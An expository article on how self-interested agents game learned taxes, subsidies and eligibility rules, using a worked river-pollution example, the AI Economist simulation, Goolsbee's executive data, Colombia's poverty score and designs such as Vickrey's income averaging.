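# How self-interested agents game learned taxes, subsidies and side payments, and which designs resist

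## What a learned incentive designer is and where it can be gamed

Incentive design is the study of how an authority can steer parties that it does not command. It pays them, taxes them or subsidises them until the choice that suits each of them also suits the group. Road tolls and electricity prices that change with the hour are familiar cases. The authority is the incentive designer, or planner. The parties it steers are the agents, and any sum that the scheme hands to an agent or takes from one is a transfer. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, write the standard model in one line: agent $i$ chooses the action that minimises

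$$\ell_i(x)+\gamma_i(x),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the agent's own cost and $\gamma_i$ is the transfer, negative when the agent receives money and positive when it pays.

Economists usually derive taxes, subsidies and side payments from a theory of how people behave. More recently, researchers have used learning algorithms, which start with little theory and adjust these transfers in response to what the agents do. But the agents adjust too, and some of their adjustments are gaming. Gaming is behaviour that raises an agent's payoff from the scheme while defeating the scheme's purpose, whether or not it breaks a rule.

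### Two farms on a river

Suppose a planner pays two farms to cut the nitrogen that runs off their fields into a river. Hill Farm can do this cheaply, but Marsh Farm, which is on wet ground, cannot. The planner wants each farm to cut ten tonnes a year. It offers $p$ euros per tonne, measures what each farm cuts, and updates $p$ every year.

Cutting $x$ tonnes costs a farm $c x^2$ euros, with $c = 100$ for Hill Farm and $c = 200$ for Marsh Farm (the figures are invented). The farm knows its own $c$ and the planner does not. Economists call such private knowledge the agent's type; it can also be a skill or a preference. A farm that cares only about this year's money picks the $x$ that maximises $px - cx^2$, which is

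$$x = \frac{p}{2c}.$$

A farm's best response is the action that gives it the highest immediate payoff under the current rule. At €2,000 a tonne, Hill Farm cuts ten tonnes and Marsh Farm cuts only five. Marsh Farm needs €4,000 a tonne to cut ten.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a rule and followers then respond to it. Tax authorities play one when they fix the triggers for an audit before anyone files a return. A planner that commits to a schedule of payments, such as an amount for each tonne the farm cuts, plays a variant called a reverse Stackelberg game. The simplest schedule is a flat rate per unit. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) uses one because a rate is enough to change an agent's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Vasileiou and colleagues prove the stronger result that, among convex schedules that depend only on the agent's own action,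 the cheapest one that works is a rate plus a constant, with the rate equal to the agent's marginal cost at the action the planner wants. The tenth tonne costs Hill Farm about €2,000, so the right rate is about €2,000 per tonne. A planner that knew $c$ could set that rate on the first day.

### Two loops of learning

A planner that does not know $c$ has to learn while the farms are learning too. The inner loop is the agents adapting to the current rule, and the outer loop is the planner adapting the rule to what it observes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, set this out as one optimisation inside another. In simplified notation:

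$$\max_{\eta}\; W(\eta,\hat\theta)-\psi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta_i=\arg\max_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta;\eta)\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $\eta$ denotes the settings of the incentive rule, $W$ the welfare of the group, $\psi$ what the incentives cost the planner, and $J_i$ agent $i$'s own long-run payoff when the agents behave according to $\theta$. The planner searches for the best rule, given that every agent does the best it can for itself under that rule.

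In practice the condition rarely holds during training. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a neural network to set income taxes in a simulated economy while other networks worked and traded in it, and all of them updated at once. New tax rates change what the agents ought to do, and their new behaviour changes which rates are good. A planner that tunes its rates against half-trained agents is misled, because those agents have not yet found their best responses. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced taxes under a ceiling on marginal rates that rose gradually from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for keeping its rates somewhat random. In a later version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) exposed the agents to highly random taxes early on, so that they knew how to respond to almost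 any schedule before the planner began to optimise in earnest.

### Three families of scheme

The schemes that researchers have put into this two-loop form fall into three families. The AI Economist belongs to the family of income taxes with redistribution. Each agent $i$ earns $z_i$ in a tax period, pays $T(z_i)$, and receives an equal share of everything collected from the $N$ agents:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} T(z_j).$$

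The planner observes income but not skill, so skill is the type. In small groups, the formula also lowers the effective marginal rate, because each agent gets back $1/N$ of its own tax. With four agents, a marginal rate of 40% works like a rate of 30%.

Subsidies from a planner, such as the river scheme, form another family. They can be the same for everyone or vary by agent. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that infers each person's preferences from past choices and offers more money for the greener option to people who seem to need more persuading. Some subsidy planners also anticipate how a payment will change what the agents learn.

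In the remaining family, the agents pay each other. If Marsh Farm lies downstream and waters its cattle from the river, it might pay Hill Farm directly. Yang and colleagues point to earlier work in which every agent learns both how to act and how much to reward the others, without a central designer. They say the weakness of this approach is that some or all of the agents must be able to learn such payments, which can't be guaranteed in an open environment.

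### Six ways to game the river scheme

Hill Farm has several ways to profit from the planner's scheme without doing what the planner is paying for.

- It can hold back its slurry in December and spread it in January, so that the emissions fall in whichever year they cost it least.
- Before the planner records a starting level it can over-fertilise, and then collect money for removing pollution that it created for the purpose.
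- It can refuse to cut at €2,000 a tonne, although that price covers its costs, and wait for the planner to raise the offer.
- It can cut as little as Marsh Farm would, year after year, until the planner classes it as a high-cost farm and pays it accordingly.
- If it knows that the planner recalculates the rate from each June's reading, it can put all its distortion into June.
- And if the planner simply asks both farms for their costs, it can overstate them.

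Most learned planners don't have agents report their preferences. Economists who design auctions care a lot about truthful reporting, but Yang and colleagues set it aside for simulations of learning agents. In many of these games everyone already knows the payoffs, so agents have nothing private to report. An agent's preferences are also just its reward function, which the planner's incentives keep changing, so the agent may have no stable valuation to report truthfully. This reasoning is fair for the simulations they have in mind, but it doesn't carry over to the farms, whose costs are real, private and fairly steady.

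### Response, gaming and evasion

Some changes in behaviour cost the planner money without being gaming. If Hill Farm plants a strip of trees along the bank because the payment makes it worthwhile, it is responding as the planner intended. A skilled worker who works less because of heavy taxes is also responding rather than gaming. The planner may dislike this, but in tax theory it has always counted as a drawback of redistribution, and a sensible planner allows for it when setting the rate.

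Evasion means hiding facts. Hill Farm evades the scheme if it runs a drain past the planner's gauge or falsifies its fertiliser records. In principle, the planner can fix this with better measurement, such as more gauges and audits, and with fines.

Agents can game a payment rule even when the planner measures everything accurately. The planner could measure the nitrogen on both farms perfectly and still pay Hill Farm for cutting from an inflated baseline, because the payment depends on the baseline and the farm really did cut. Araldo and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2014 study by Firpo and co-authors, in which some people reduced their hours to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed. Checking their hours would have found nothing false, because they did work less, so any remedy has to change the rule itself.

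Lying about costs falls between the two. It hides a fact, as evasion does, but no gauge can measure a farm's costs, so the planner usually cannot catch the lie by monitoring more closely and must again rely on the design of the rule. Economists make a similar distinction between moral hazard, where the planner observes actions imperfectly, as with evasion, and adverse selection, where it does not know the agents' preferences, as when a farm pretends to have high costs.

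### Planners that assume best responses

How exposed a planner is depends heavily on how far ahead the agents look. A myopic agent maximises its payoff in the current round. A non-myopic agent will give up payoff now in order to change how the planner treats it later. The usual model, which Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, adopt, has the agent maximise

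$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is its payoff in round $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the future (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the transfer $\gamma_i$ above). A low $\gamma$ can mean impatience, or doubt about still being in the game next year.

Many learning planners assume myopic agents because the assumption lets them infer an agent's type from its behaviour. If Hill Farm always plays its best response, then $x = p/2c$, and the planner can solve for the type, $c = p/2x$, from one observation. Vasileiou and colleagues generalise this to several agents whose costs depend on one another. Their planner alternates between random trial payments, which reveal information, and the best payment given its current estimate. It can handle noisy observations because the noise has a mean of zero and averages out over time, but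 deliberate distortion doesn't average out because it pushes the estimate the same way every year.

In a trial year, the planner pays €2,000 a tonne. Hill Farm, looking ahead, cuts five tonnes instead of its best response of ten, and earns €7,500 instead of €10,000. The planner computes $c = 2{,}000/(2\times 5) = 200$, concludes that the farm has high costs, and raises the rate to €4,000. Hill Farm now cuts ten tonnes, as a high-cost farm would, and earns €30,000 a year. Giving up €2,500 once gains it €20,000 a year, which is worth doing for any $\gamma$ above one eighth. The farm has to stay at ten tonnes, because cutting twenty, its best response to the new rate, would earn it €40,000 that year but reveal its low costs.

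The river gets its ten tonnes, so a planner that looks only at pollution will think the scheme a success. The loss appears in the budget, and researchers measure it with regret, the gap between how a learner did over time and how it could have done. They use two yardsticks. Haghtalab and colleagues compare the planner with the best single rule in hindsight:

$$R(T)=\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(x,\mathrm{br}_t(x))-u(x_t,y_t)\big],$$

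where $u$ is the planner's payoff, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are what the planner and the agent actually did, and $\mathrm{br}_t(x)$ is the agent's best response to rule $x$. (Ties go to the planner, and with chance in play the sum becomes an expectation.) The yardstick thus assumes honest agents even when the real ones are not. Vasileiou and colleagues instead compare the planner with an oracle that knew the agents' types from the start. For two farms with constant costs and separate rates the yardsticks agree. If costs changed with the weather, the oracle would reset the rates every year and the best fixed rule could not, so the oracle is the harder standard.

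On either count, the planner's regret over Hill Farm stays at €20,000 a year for as long as the pretence lasts, so total regret grows in proportion to $T$, the number of rounds. When a planner learns successfully, its total regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, show that the farm's calculation is no quirk of convenient numbers. In their game a leader estimates one follower's type from noisy observations of its actions, and the follower's expected cost in each round comes to

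$$D m^2 + q\,(z - z^\star)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Here $m$ is how far the follower departs from its myopic best response, $z$ is the leader's current estimate of the follower's type, and $z^\star$ is the estimate that would suit the follower best; $D$ and $q$ are positive. Departing raises the follower's cost today through the $m^2$ term but can lower its later costs by moving $z$ towards $z^\star$. Unless the type is zero, $z^\star$ differs from the truth, so the follower prefers the leader's estimate to be somewhat wrong. The best achievable worst-case regret grows only like $\log T$ against a follower that never departs, but like $T$ against one whose allowance for departing grows in proportion to the length of the game. The result covers a single follower with quadratic costs and an incentive rule of fixed form, so the exact rates may not carry over to richer settings, though the follower's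 motive to distort the estimate probably does.

Haghtalab and colleagues add that a planner that responds quickly to each observation makes the problem worse, because the agent is rewarded sooner for misleading it.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error on a reward, can learn such behaviour without any notion of cheating, but only within the time span and actions that their training covers. In the 2021 AI Economist, each agent maximises its utility over one simulated run of ten tax years. The planner can change the rates from year to year within a run, so an agent can learn to act with next year's rates in view. The planner's network also changes between runs, but the agents' objective doesn't reward them for misleading the planner across runs. A farmer who expects to work the same land for thirty years does have a reason to mislead the planner over the long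 term. The simulated workers can also only gather, trade and build, so they cannot hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that which tax schedule comes out best in the AI Economist depends on there being no responses outside the actions that the simulation models.

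## Shifting income between years to pay less tax

When Hill Farm spreads December's slurry in January, the river receives the same nitrogen, but the planner records it in a different year. The simulated workers in the AI Economist similarly learned to shift income between tax years, and Zheng and colleagues measured how much tax this saved them. They published the experiment as a preprint in 2020 and in final form in 2022, so it is old by the standards of machine learning.

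### An economy with ten tax years

Zheng and colleagues call their simulated economy Gather-Trade-Build. It is a game on a grid in which workers walk around, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses up one unit of each material and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action costs effort. A worker's utility depends on the coins $C$ that it has accumulated and the total effort $L$ that it has spent:

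$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,\qquad \eta>0,$$

so each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before. Zheng and colleagues ran the economy with four workers and with ten. The most skilled learned to buy materials and build, and the least skilled learned to gather and sell, although nobody had programmed these roles.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, in multiples of 5% from 0 to 100%. Zheng and colleagues copied the fixed bracket cut-offs from the 2018 US federal schedule at one coin per $1,000, so the top bracket starts at about 510 coins. At the end of the year the workers pay their tax and share the revenue equally.

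The rules make it easy to shift income. Utility depends on accumulated coins, and workers have no living expenses, so a year of low income doesn't harm them. A worker's taxable income is the change in its coins since the year began, so a builder can buy wood and stone in one year, which lowers that year's income, and build the houses in the next. Workers can also see the current tax rates, how much of the tax year has passed, and the marginal rate their income has reached so far.

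### Training the workers and the planner together

Zheng and colleagues trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes before adding the planner. Many actions take effort and few earn anything, so an untrained worker that faces the full penalty for effort can learn to do nothing. To prevent this, the researchers started with a low penalty and raised it gradually.

The stage with taxes, under the rising ceiling on rates, lasted a billion steps. The planner began to optimise in earnest at roughly 30 million steps, as its reward for randomness faded. When Zheng and colleagues let that reward fade too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the workers' poor choices distorted the welfare signal it was learning from. Even with the staging, welfare fell while the taxes came in, and it swung widely before settling.

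All the workers share one neural network and differ only in what they observe, so a trick that one worker discovers is available to every other worker in the same position. This probably helps gaming spread.

### What the high earners learned

By the end of training, the high earners had switched from a steady income to earning a lot in some tax years and little in others, which put more of their income into brackets with low rates. The 2020 preprint by Zheng and colleagues shows this for the most skilled worker, whose income swings widely around its average from year to year.

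To measure the saving, they compared the tax that a worker really owed with the tax it would have owed on its average income every year. If $T_y$ is the tax schedule in year $y$, $z_y$ the worker's income in that year and $\bar z$ its average over the run, the saving is

$$S=\sum_{y=1}^{10}\big[T_y(\bar z)-T_y(z_y)\big].$$

High earners saved tax by shifting income between years under the AI Economist's taxes and under taxes set by economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, but not under a simulated version of the progressive US federal schedule. Salesforce, the software company whose research arm built the AI Economist, says the gaming appeared under the first two schedules because they had lower rates in some higher brackets.

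### Why uneven income can pay

A tax schedule is concave where the marginal rate falls as income rises, and convex where the rate rises. Jensen's inequality, a basic result about averages, implies that under a concave schedule $T$ that stays the same for $Y$ years,

$$\sum_{y=1}^{Y}T(z_y)\;\le\;Y\,T(\bar z).$$

Under a concave tax schedule, an uneven income is never taxed more than a steady one with the same total, and it is usually taxed less. The reverse holds under a convex schedule.

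Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on everything above. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 each year, or 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 50 on the first 100 coins and 10 on the second, or 60 in total. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 10 each year, or 20 in total, while the uneven one pays 10 plus 50, or 60.

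The saving comes from the cut-off where the rate drops. If the rate falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ at income $b$, a worker that earns $b-d$ one year and $b+d$ the next, instead of $b$ in both, saves $(\tau_1-\tau_2)d$, as long as neither income crosses another cut-off. A schedule that falls at only one point can therefore be open to gaming. In the four-worker economy, the AI Economist's schedule had its highest average rates between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. A high earner that alternates between high and low incomes can pay the high rates on the whole middle band only every other year. At least 64% more yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins under this schedule than under the other tax systems. That fits this pattern, though workers responding to the low rate would also produce some of the increase.

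The other workers pay for part of the saving. In the four-worker economy, when one worker avoids 40 coins of tax, everyone's share of the revenue drops by 10, so that worker gains 30 overall and the other three lose 10 each.

With subsidies, rising rates rather than falling ones reward shifting between years, because the agent wants the total to be large. If the river planner paid €1,000 a tonne for the first ten tonnes cut each year and €3,000 for each further tonne, Hill Farm would earn €20,000 over two years by cutting ten tonnes a year. It would earn €40,000 by moving slurry across New Year so that the planner records cuts of twenty tonnes and then none. So a planner that wants steady behaviour should be wary of falling tax rates and rising subsidy rates.

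The argument from Jensen's inequality assumes that the tax schedule stays the same from year to year. When rates change, shifting income can reduce tax under any schedule, because a worker that expects higher rates next year benefits from earning more now. The AI Economist could reset its rates every year, whereas the simulated US schedule never changed. The absence of gaming under the US schedule therefore fits the concavity argument, but it doesn't rule out that changing rates also contributed to the gaming under the AI Economist.

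### What the welfare gains show

The formula that Zheng and colleagues used as their main comparison sets the marginal rate at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the weight the planner puts on the welfare of people who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ is larger when more people earn around $z$ relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when the share of each extra coin that people keep rises by 1%. Saez derived the formula for an economy in which everyone chooses once. Zheng and colleagues tested a one-period economy with 100 workers, who had no other year to move income into. The learned tax and the formula gave nearly the same rates and the same welfare.

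In the ten-year economy, the learned tax beat the Saez tax on two measures. The first is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to the poor. The second is productivity, the total number of coins, multiplied by equality, which is one minus a scaled Gini index (a standard measure of inequality). With four workers, the learned tax scored more than 8% higher on the first measure and more than 12% higher on the second. With ten workers, it scored 2% and 8.6% higher.

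The 2020 preprint reported a 16% gain on the second measure. It estimated the elasticity from recent incomes and tax rates, while the 2022 version tried many values and used the best one for the Saez tax. This fairer comparison probably accounts for some of the drop.

The workers were gaming the taxes while Zheng and colleagues measured welfare, so the gains already account for the planner's losses from gaming. The results show that a planner trained against agents that shift their income can still do well by its own measure, but not that it stopped them from shifting it. Gaming tended to rise with tax revenue in all the tax systems. The AI Economist lost more revenue as gaming increased, though it still collected the most after these losses. Its reward depended only on welfare, so it was rewarded for reducing gaming only when that raised welfare. The workers also gamed the Saez tax, so comparing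 the two systems doesn't show how much of the gain came from coping better with gaming.

The US tax schedule, which nobody gamed, scored lower than the learned tax on equality times productivity, except in one ten-worker layout where the difference was not statistically significant.

In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues tried a learned tax schedule on people recruited online and paid by their results. They removed trading and lowered the bracket cut-offs to a third of their original values, because people earned less than the trained agents, but they did not retrain the tax. The learned tax matched the Saez tax on equality times productivity and beat it on the measure that favours the poor. Planners that had kept more randomness in their rates transferred less well, an early sign that learned tax policies can fail with unfamiliar agents. The trial compared the schedules on welfare,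 so it doesn't show whether people shift their income as the simulated workers did.

The comparison with Saez also turned up a problem with estimating how people respond to tax. Zheng and colleagues ran the economy under a range of flat tax rates, fitted a line to the incomes and got an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3. With illustrative values of $G=0$ and $a=2$, the formula gives a rate of about 36% for the first elasticity and 14% for the second. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. When the top builder's tax rate rises, it buys fewer materials, which lowers prices and the gatherers' incomes even though the gatherers' own rates haven't changed. Shifting income between years may add to the mismatch, since agents gain nothing from it under a flat rate, so an estimate from flat rates would miss it.

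### Executives before the 1993 tax rise

People also shift income between years when they can choose when it arises. Before the United States raised its top income tax rates in 1993, many executives held stock options, which produced taxable income on whatever day they chose to exercise them. In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), the economist Austan Goolsbee studied the pay of several thousand executives from 1991 to 1995. Their taxable income fell sharply when the higher rates arrived, but almost all of the fall was a change in timing. Executives exercised many more options the year before the rise and fewer the year it took effect. Those without options responded only about a sixth as much, while salaries and bonuses either didn't respond or were too small to matter.

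One man accounted for over 2% of the fall in wage and salary income among the million richest taxpayers. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business identifies him as Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, who cashed in almost $200 million of options on 30 November 1992 and none in 1993. According to The Independent, Eisner said he did this out of duty to Disney's shareholders. The planned reform would have stopped companies from deducting salaries above $1 million from their taxable profits, so the timing could have saved tax for Disney as well as for him.

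These executives gained because they knew the rates were about to change. A concave tax schedule doesn't explain their behaviour, since marginal rates rose with income both before and after the reform. A planner that updates its rates every year gives agents the same opportunity repeatedly if they can predict the updates.

The study also shows how retimed income can mislead a planner that learns from recent data. The elasticity of taxable income was above 1 in the short run, but after a year it was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero. With the same illustrative figures as before, the Saez formula gives a top rate of 33% for an elasticity of 1 and 56% for an elasticity of 0.4. A planner that looked only at 1992 and 1993 would have overestimated how strongly high earners respond to tax and set their rates too low.

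### Schedules without falling rates

The most direct remedy is to forbid the planner from setting a lower rate on a higher bracket. This is easy to build into a learned planner. Zheng and colleagues already blocked some of the planner's choices during training to enforce the ceiling on rates, and they could block rates that fall as income rises in the same way.

Such a rule lowers welfare when the best schedule has falling rates. In Gather-Trade-Build, the Saez formula gives lower rates at the top because the simulated economy has fewer very high incomes than real ones tend to have. Zheng and colleagues did not include a learned planner restricted to rising rates in their comparison, so the size of the welfare loss is unknown. The loss might be small in an economy with a longer tail of high incomes, where the formula gives rising rates anyway.

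Rising rates also penalise people whose incomes vary through no choice of their own. In the example with 10% on the first 100 coins and 50% above, the worker with an uneven income pays 60 coins and the steady one pays 20, even if the first worker is a farmer who had one good harvest and one bad. The extra tax will fall on people who can't control when they earn, because those who can will smooth their income to avoid it.

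Only a flat tax rate that stays the same from year to year gives agents no tax reason to shift income between years. A flat tax still redistributes from rich to poor because everyone receives an equal share of the revenue, but the planner can no longer tax low, middle and high incomes at different rates.

### Taxing cumulative income

Vickrey (1939), in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes*, proposed keeping graduated rates but taxing people on what they earn over many years. He objected to applying graduated rates to each year's income separately because this taxed fluctuating incomes more heavily than steady ones and encouraged taxpayers to move income between years, which had led to complicated rules against it. From 1928 to 1932, Wisconsin had taxed people on the simple average of their last three years' income. The state had trouble collecting from people who moved away, and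 when incomes collapsed in the Depression, taxpayers objected to being taxed on earlier, better years.

In Vickrey's method, the tax office adds up a taxpayer's income since the averaging period began, including interest on the taxes already paid. It finds the steady yearly income that would have produced the same total and calculates the tax on it at each year's rates. The taxpayer now owes that amount minus the taxes already paid, with interest.

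He gives the example of someone who earned $9,200 in 1937 and paid $252 in tax, then earned $18,500 in 1938. The two years' income plus 5% interest on the 1937 tax comes to $27,712.60, and the tax on that total is $1,204.02. Subtracting the 1937 payment with interest, $264.60, leaves $939.42 to pay for 1938. At the annual rates behind his table, the 1938 tax would have been $1,065.

Ignoring interest, the method gives these results in the two-year examples:

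| Rates | Earns 100, then 100 | Earns 200, then 0 | Either pattern, taxed cumulatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100, 10% above | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 10% on the first 100, 50% above | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Timing no longer affects the total tax in either case, but it still affects how much is due each year. With rising rates, the worker that earns 200 first pays 60, then gets 40 back in the year it earns nothing. With falling rates, it pays 60, then owes another 40 that year. Vickrey proved that a taxpayer whose income drops below its average never owes more than under annual assessment, but his proof assumes that rates rise with income and stay the same from year to year. A planner that combines cumulative taxation with falling rates would have to make agents save or let them borrow to avoid the complaint Wisconsin faced.

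The method also removes most of the gain from timing income around a rate change, because income counts towards the same average whichever year it arrives in. An executive who cashed in options a year early would still be taxed as if the money were spread over the whole period. But if rates rise sharply as someone's income falls, their bill can be unreasonably large, and Vickrey suggested capping the payment in such cases.

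Averaging only stops shifts within the averaging period, but people can still move income from the end of one period to the start of the next. Vickrey therefore favoured long periods, ideally from adulthood to death, with a valuation of the taxpayer's assets at the end. In the AI Economist, the whole ten-year run could serve as the period, leaving no later period to move income into. Outside a simulation, the planner has to keep a reliable account for every agent throughout the averaging period, and an agent that can leave and return as a newcomer could reset its account.

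*On Vickrey's Income Averaging*, a 2020 working paper, derives the weight of each past year in an income average from a few axioms. It finds that over a long horizon the weights decline exponentially, so recent years count more. Under falling rates, anyone who could swing their income slowly enough for the average to move with it would still gain.

Vickrey acknowledged that averaging has drawbacks, including record-keeping, a more complicated calculation, separate tables for taxpayers who have been averaging for different numbers of years, and occasional refunds. The Tokyo Foundation reports that a 2017 survey by Gordon and Wen found that the welfare gains from averaging are generally low but can be high for people with high incomes, the group that did the shifting in both the simulation and Goolsbee's data.

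## Producing the measured behaviour instead of the wanted one

Workers who shift income between years change when the planner records it. Agents can also change what the planner records without changing the thing it cares about. The river planner wants cleaner water, but it pays on the reading of a gauge. Suppose the gauge detects nitrate and misses ammonium, another form of nitrogen. Hill Farm can lower the reading by putting less nitrogen on its fields, or by switching to a fertiliser whose run-off contains more ammonium. Cutting $a$ tonnes costs it $100a^2$ euros, as before. Disguising $g$ tonnes as ammonium costs only $25g^2$. At €2,000 a tonne, the farm uses each method until one more tonne would cost it €2,000:

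$$a=\frac{2000}{2\times 100}=10,\qquad g=\frac{2000}{2\times 25}=40.$$

The planner records a fall of fifty tonnes and pays €100,000, but the river benefits from only ten of those tonnes. Before the payments began, the farm had no reason to switch fertiliser, so the gauge was a fair guide to the state of the river. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. When the planner pays on a measure, agents change the measure in whatever way costs them least.

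Knowing about the trick doesn't give the planner its ten tonnes back. Suppose it values each tonne that the river really gains at $V$, and treats payments as money changing hands rather than as a loss. Its best rate is then

$$p=V\times\frac{25}{100+25}=\frac{V}{5},$$

because only one tonne in five on the gauge is real. If $V$ is €2,000, the planner should pay €400, and Hill Farm will cut two tonnes.

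### Payments that draw effort away from other work

Paying on a measure can do harm even when nobody disguises anything. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In a two-task form, suppose Hill Farm can cut nitrogen, which the gauge measures, and can also stop its soil from washing into the river, which nothing measures. It does some soil work anyway, because it wants to keep its soil. If $a$ is the effort on nitrogen and $b$ the effort on soil, the farm maximises

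$$pa+vb-\left(\tfrac12 a^2+\tfrac12 b^2+\theta ab\right),$$

where $v$ is what soil work is worth to the farm and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete for the same hours. The farm's best choice is

$$a=\frac{p-\theta v}{1-\theta^2},\qquad b=\frac{v-\theta p}{1-\theta^2}.$$

Raising $p$ increases work on nitrogen and reduces work on soil. If a unit of nitrogen work is worth $A$ to the planner and a unit of soil work is worth $B$, the best rate is

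$$p=A-\theta B.$$

With $A=10$, $B=8$ and $\theta=0.5$, the planner should pay 6 for nitrogen rather than 10. If soil work were worth 20, the planner should pay nothing for nitrogen, even though the gauge measures it perfectly. The formula holds while the farm does some of both kinds of work. A farm that would neglect its soil anyway has little soil work to lose, so the planner can pay it the full rate.

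Holmström and Milgrom's own model adds noisy measurements and an agent who dislikes risk, which push the rate lower still. They used it to explain why employers so often pay a fixed salary when part of a job is hard to measure, as with teachers whose pupils sit tests. Their other remedy is to split the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. A planner could do the same by paying different farms for different things, if the farms don't share labour.

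### Yes-or-no decisions

Many schemes give agents a place on a programme instead of a rate per unit. Machine-learning researchers study gaming of such decisions as strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a Stackelberg game between a Jury, which publishes a rule $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1), and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may change its features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The Contestant chooses

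$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{y}\; f(y)-c(x,y).$$

The Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it moves only if the move costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decision to match the Contestant's true class before any move.

"Strategic Classification" starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Suppose a place is worth €200 to every family, a book costs €2, and the school wants the families that own more than 100 books. If it sets the bar at 100, a family with one book will buy 99 more. If it sets the bar at 200, only families that already own more than 100 will find it worth buying the rest, so the school selects exactly the families it wanted. But a family with 110 books has to buy 90 that nobody will read, and the school's objective ignores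 that cost.

Raising the bar in this way works in general when costs are separable, meaning that each set of features has its own cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that only has to search for a single threshold and gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. They also tested the method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was partly wrong.

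Hardt and colleagues proved that without separable costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can always find even a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. These are worst-case results, so a planner may still find good rules for the cases it meets. When the Jury retrains its rule repeatedly, how fast each side learns also matters.

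A more practical weakness is that the Jury has to know the costs. If some parents own a bookshop, the higher bar admits booksellers.

### A poverty score in Colombia

Governments that cannot observe income often decide who is poor from things they can observe. Colombia scored households from 0 to 100, based on an interview about their housing, possessions and family, and town households scoring 47 or less qualified for many social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined how the scores were distributed in each year's interviews.

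In the early years, the distribution of household poverty scores was smooth across the cut-off of 47. After the national government released the scoring formula to local officials in the late 1990s, a sharp drop appeared exactly at the cut-off, with many households just below it and few just above. Poverty would not naturally change abruptly at 47, so the drop is good evidence of manipulation. It was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were involved. Some of them had earlier timed the interviews around elections.

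Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite the study's estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget, along with its anecdotes of people who moved or hid their assets, or borrowed and lent children. Hiding a television is evasion that an inspector could find, but a household that really has an extra child on the day of the interview is answering truthfully, and the problem is that the question was badly chosen.

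### Pricing in manipulation in Kenya

Keeping the formula secret would have delayed the cliff in Colombia. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Björkegren and colleagues add that regulators increasingly require institutions to explain automated decisions. Companies that keep their models secret and retrain them when people learn to game them may never settle on a stable rule. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining sometimes converged slowly or not at all.

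Their alternative is to estimate what each behaviour costs to fake and build those costs into the rule. If a decision adds up behaviours $x$ with weights $\beta$, and a person pays a quadratic cost with matrix $C_i$ for departing from usual behaviour, then that person will shift to

$$x_i(\beta)=x_i(0)+C_i^{-1}\beta.$$

An ordinary model fits $\beta$ to the behaviour $x_i(0)$ that people show when nothing depends on it. Björkegren and colleagues fit $\beta$ to $x_i(\beta)$, the behaviour they expect once people know the rule. Their method puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake, but fits the original data less well.

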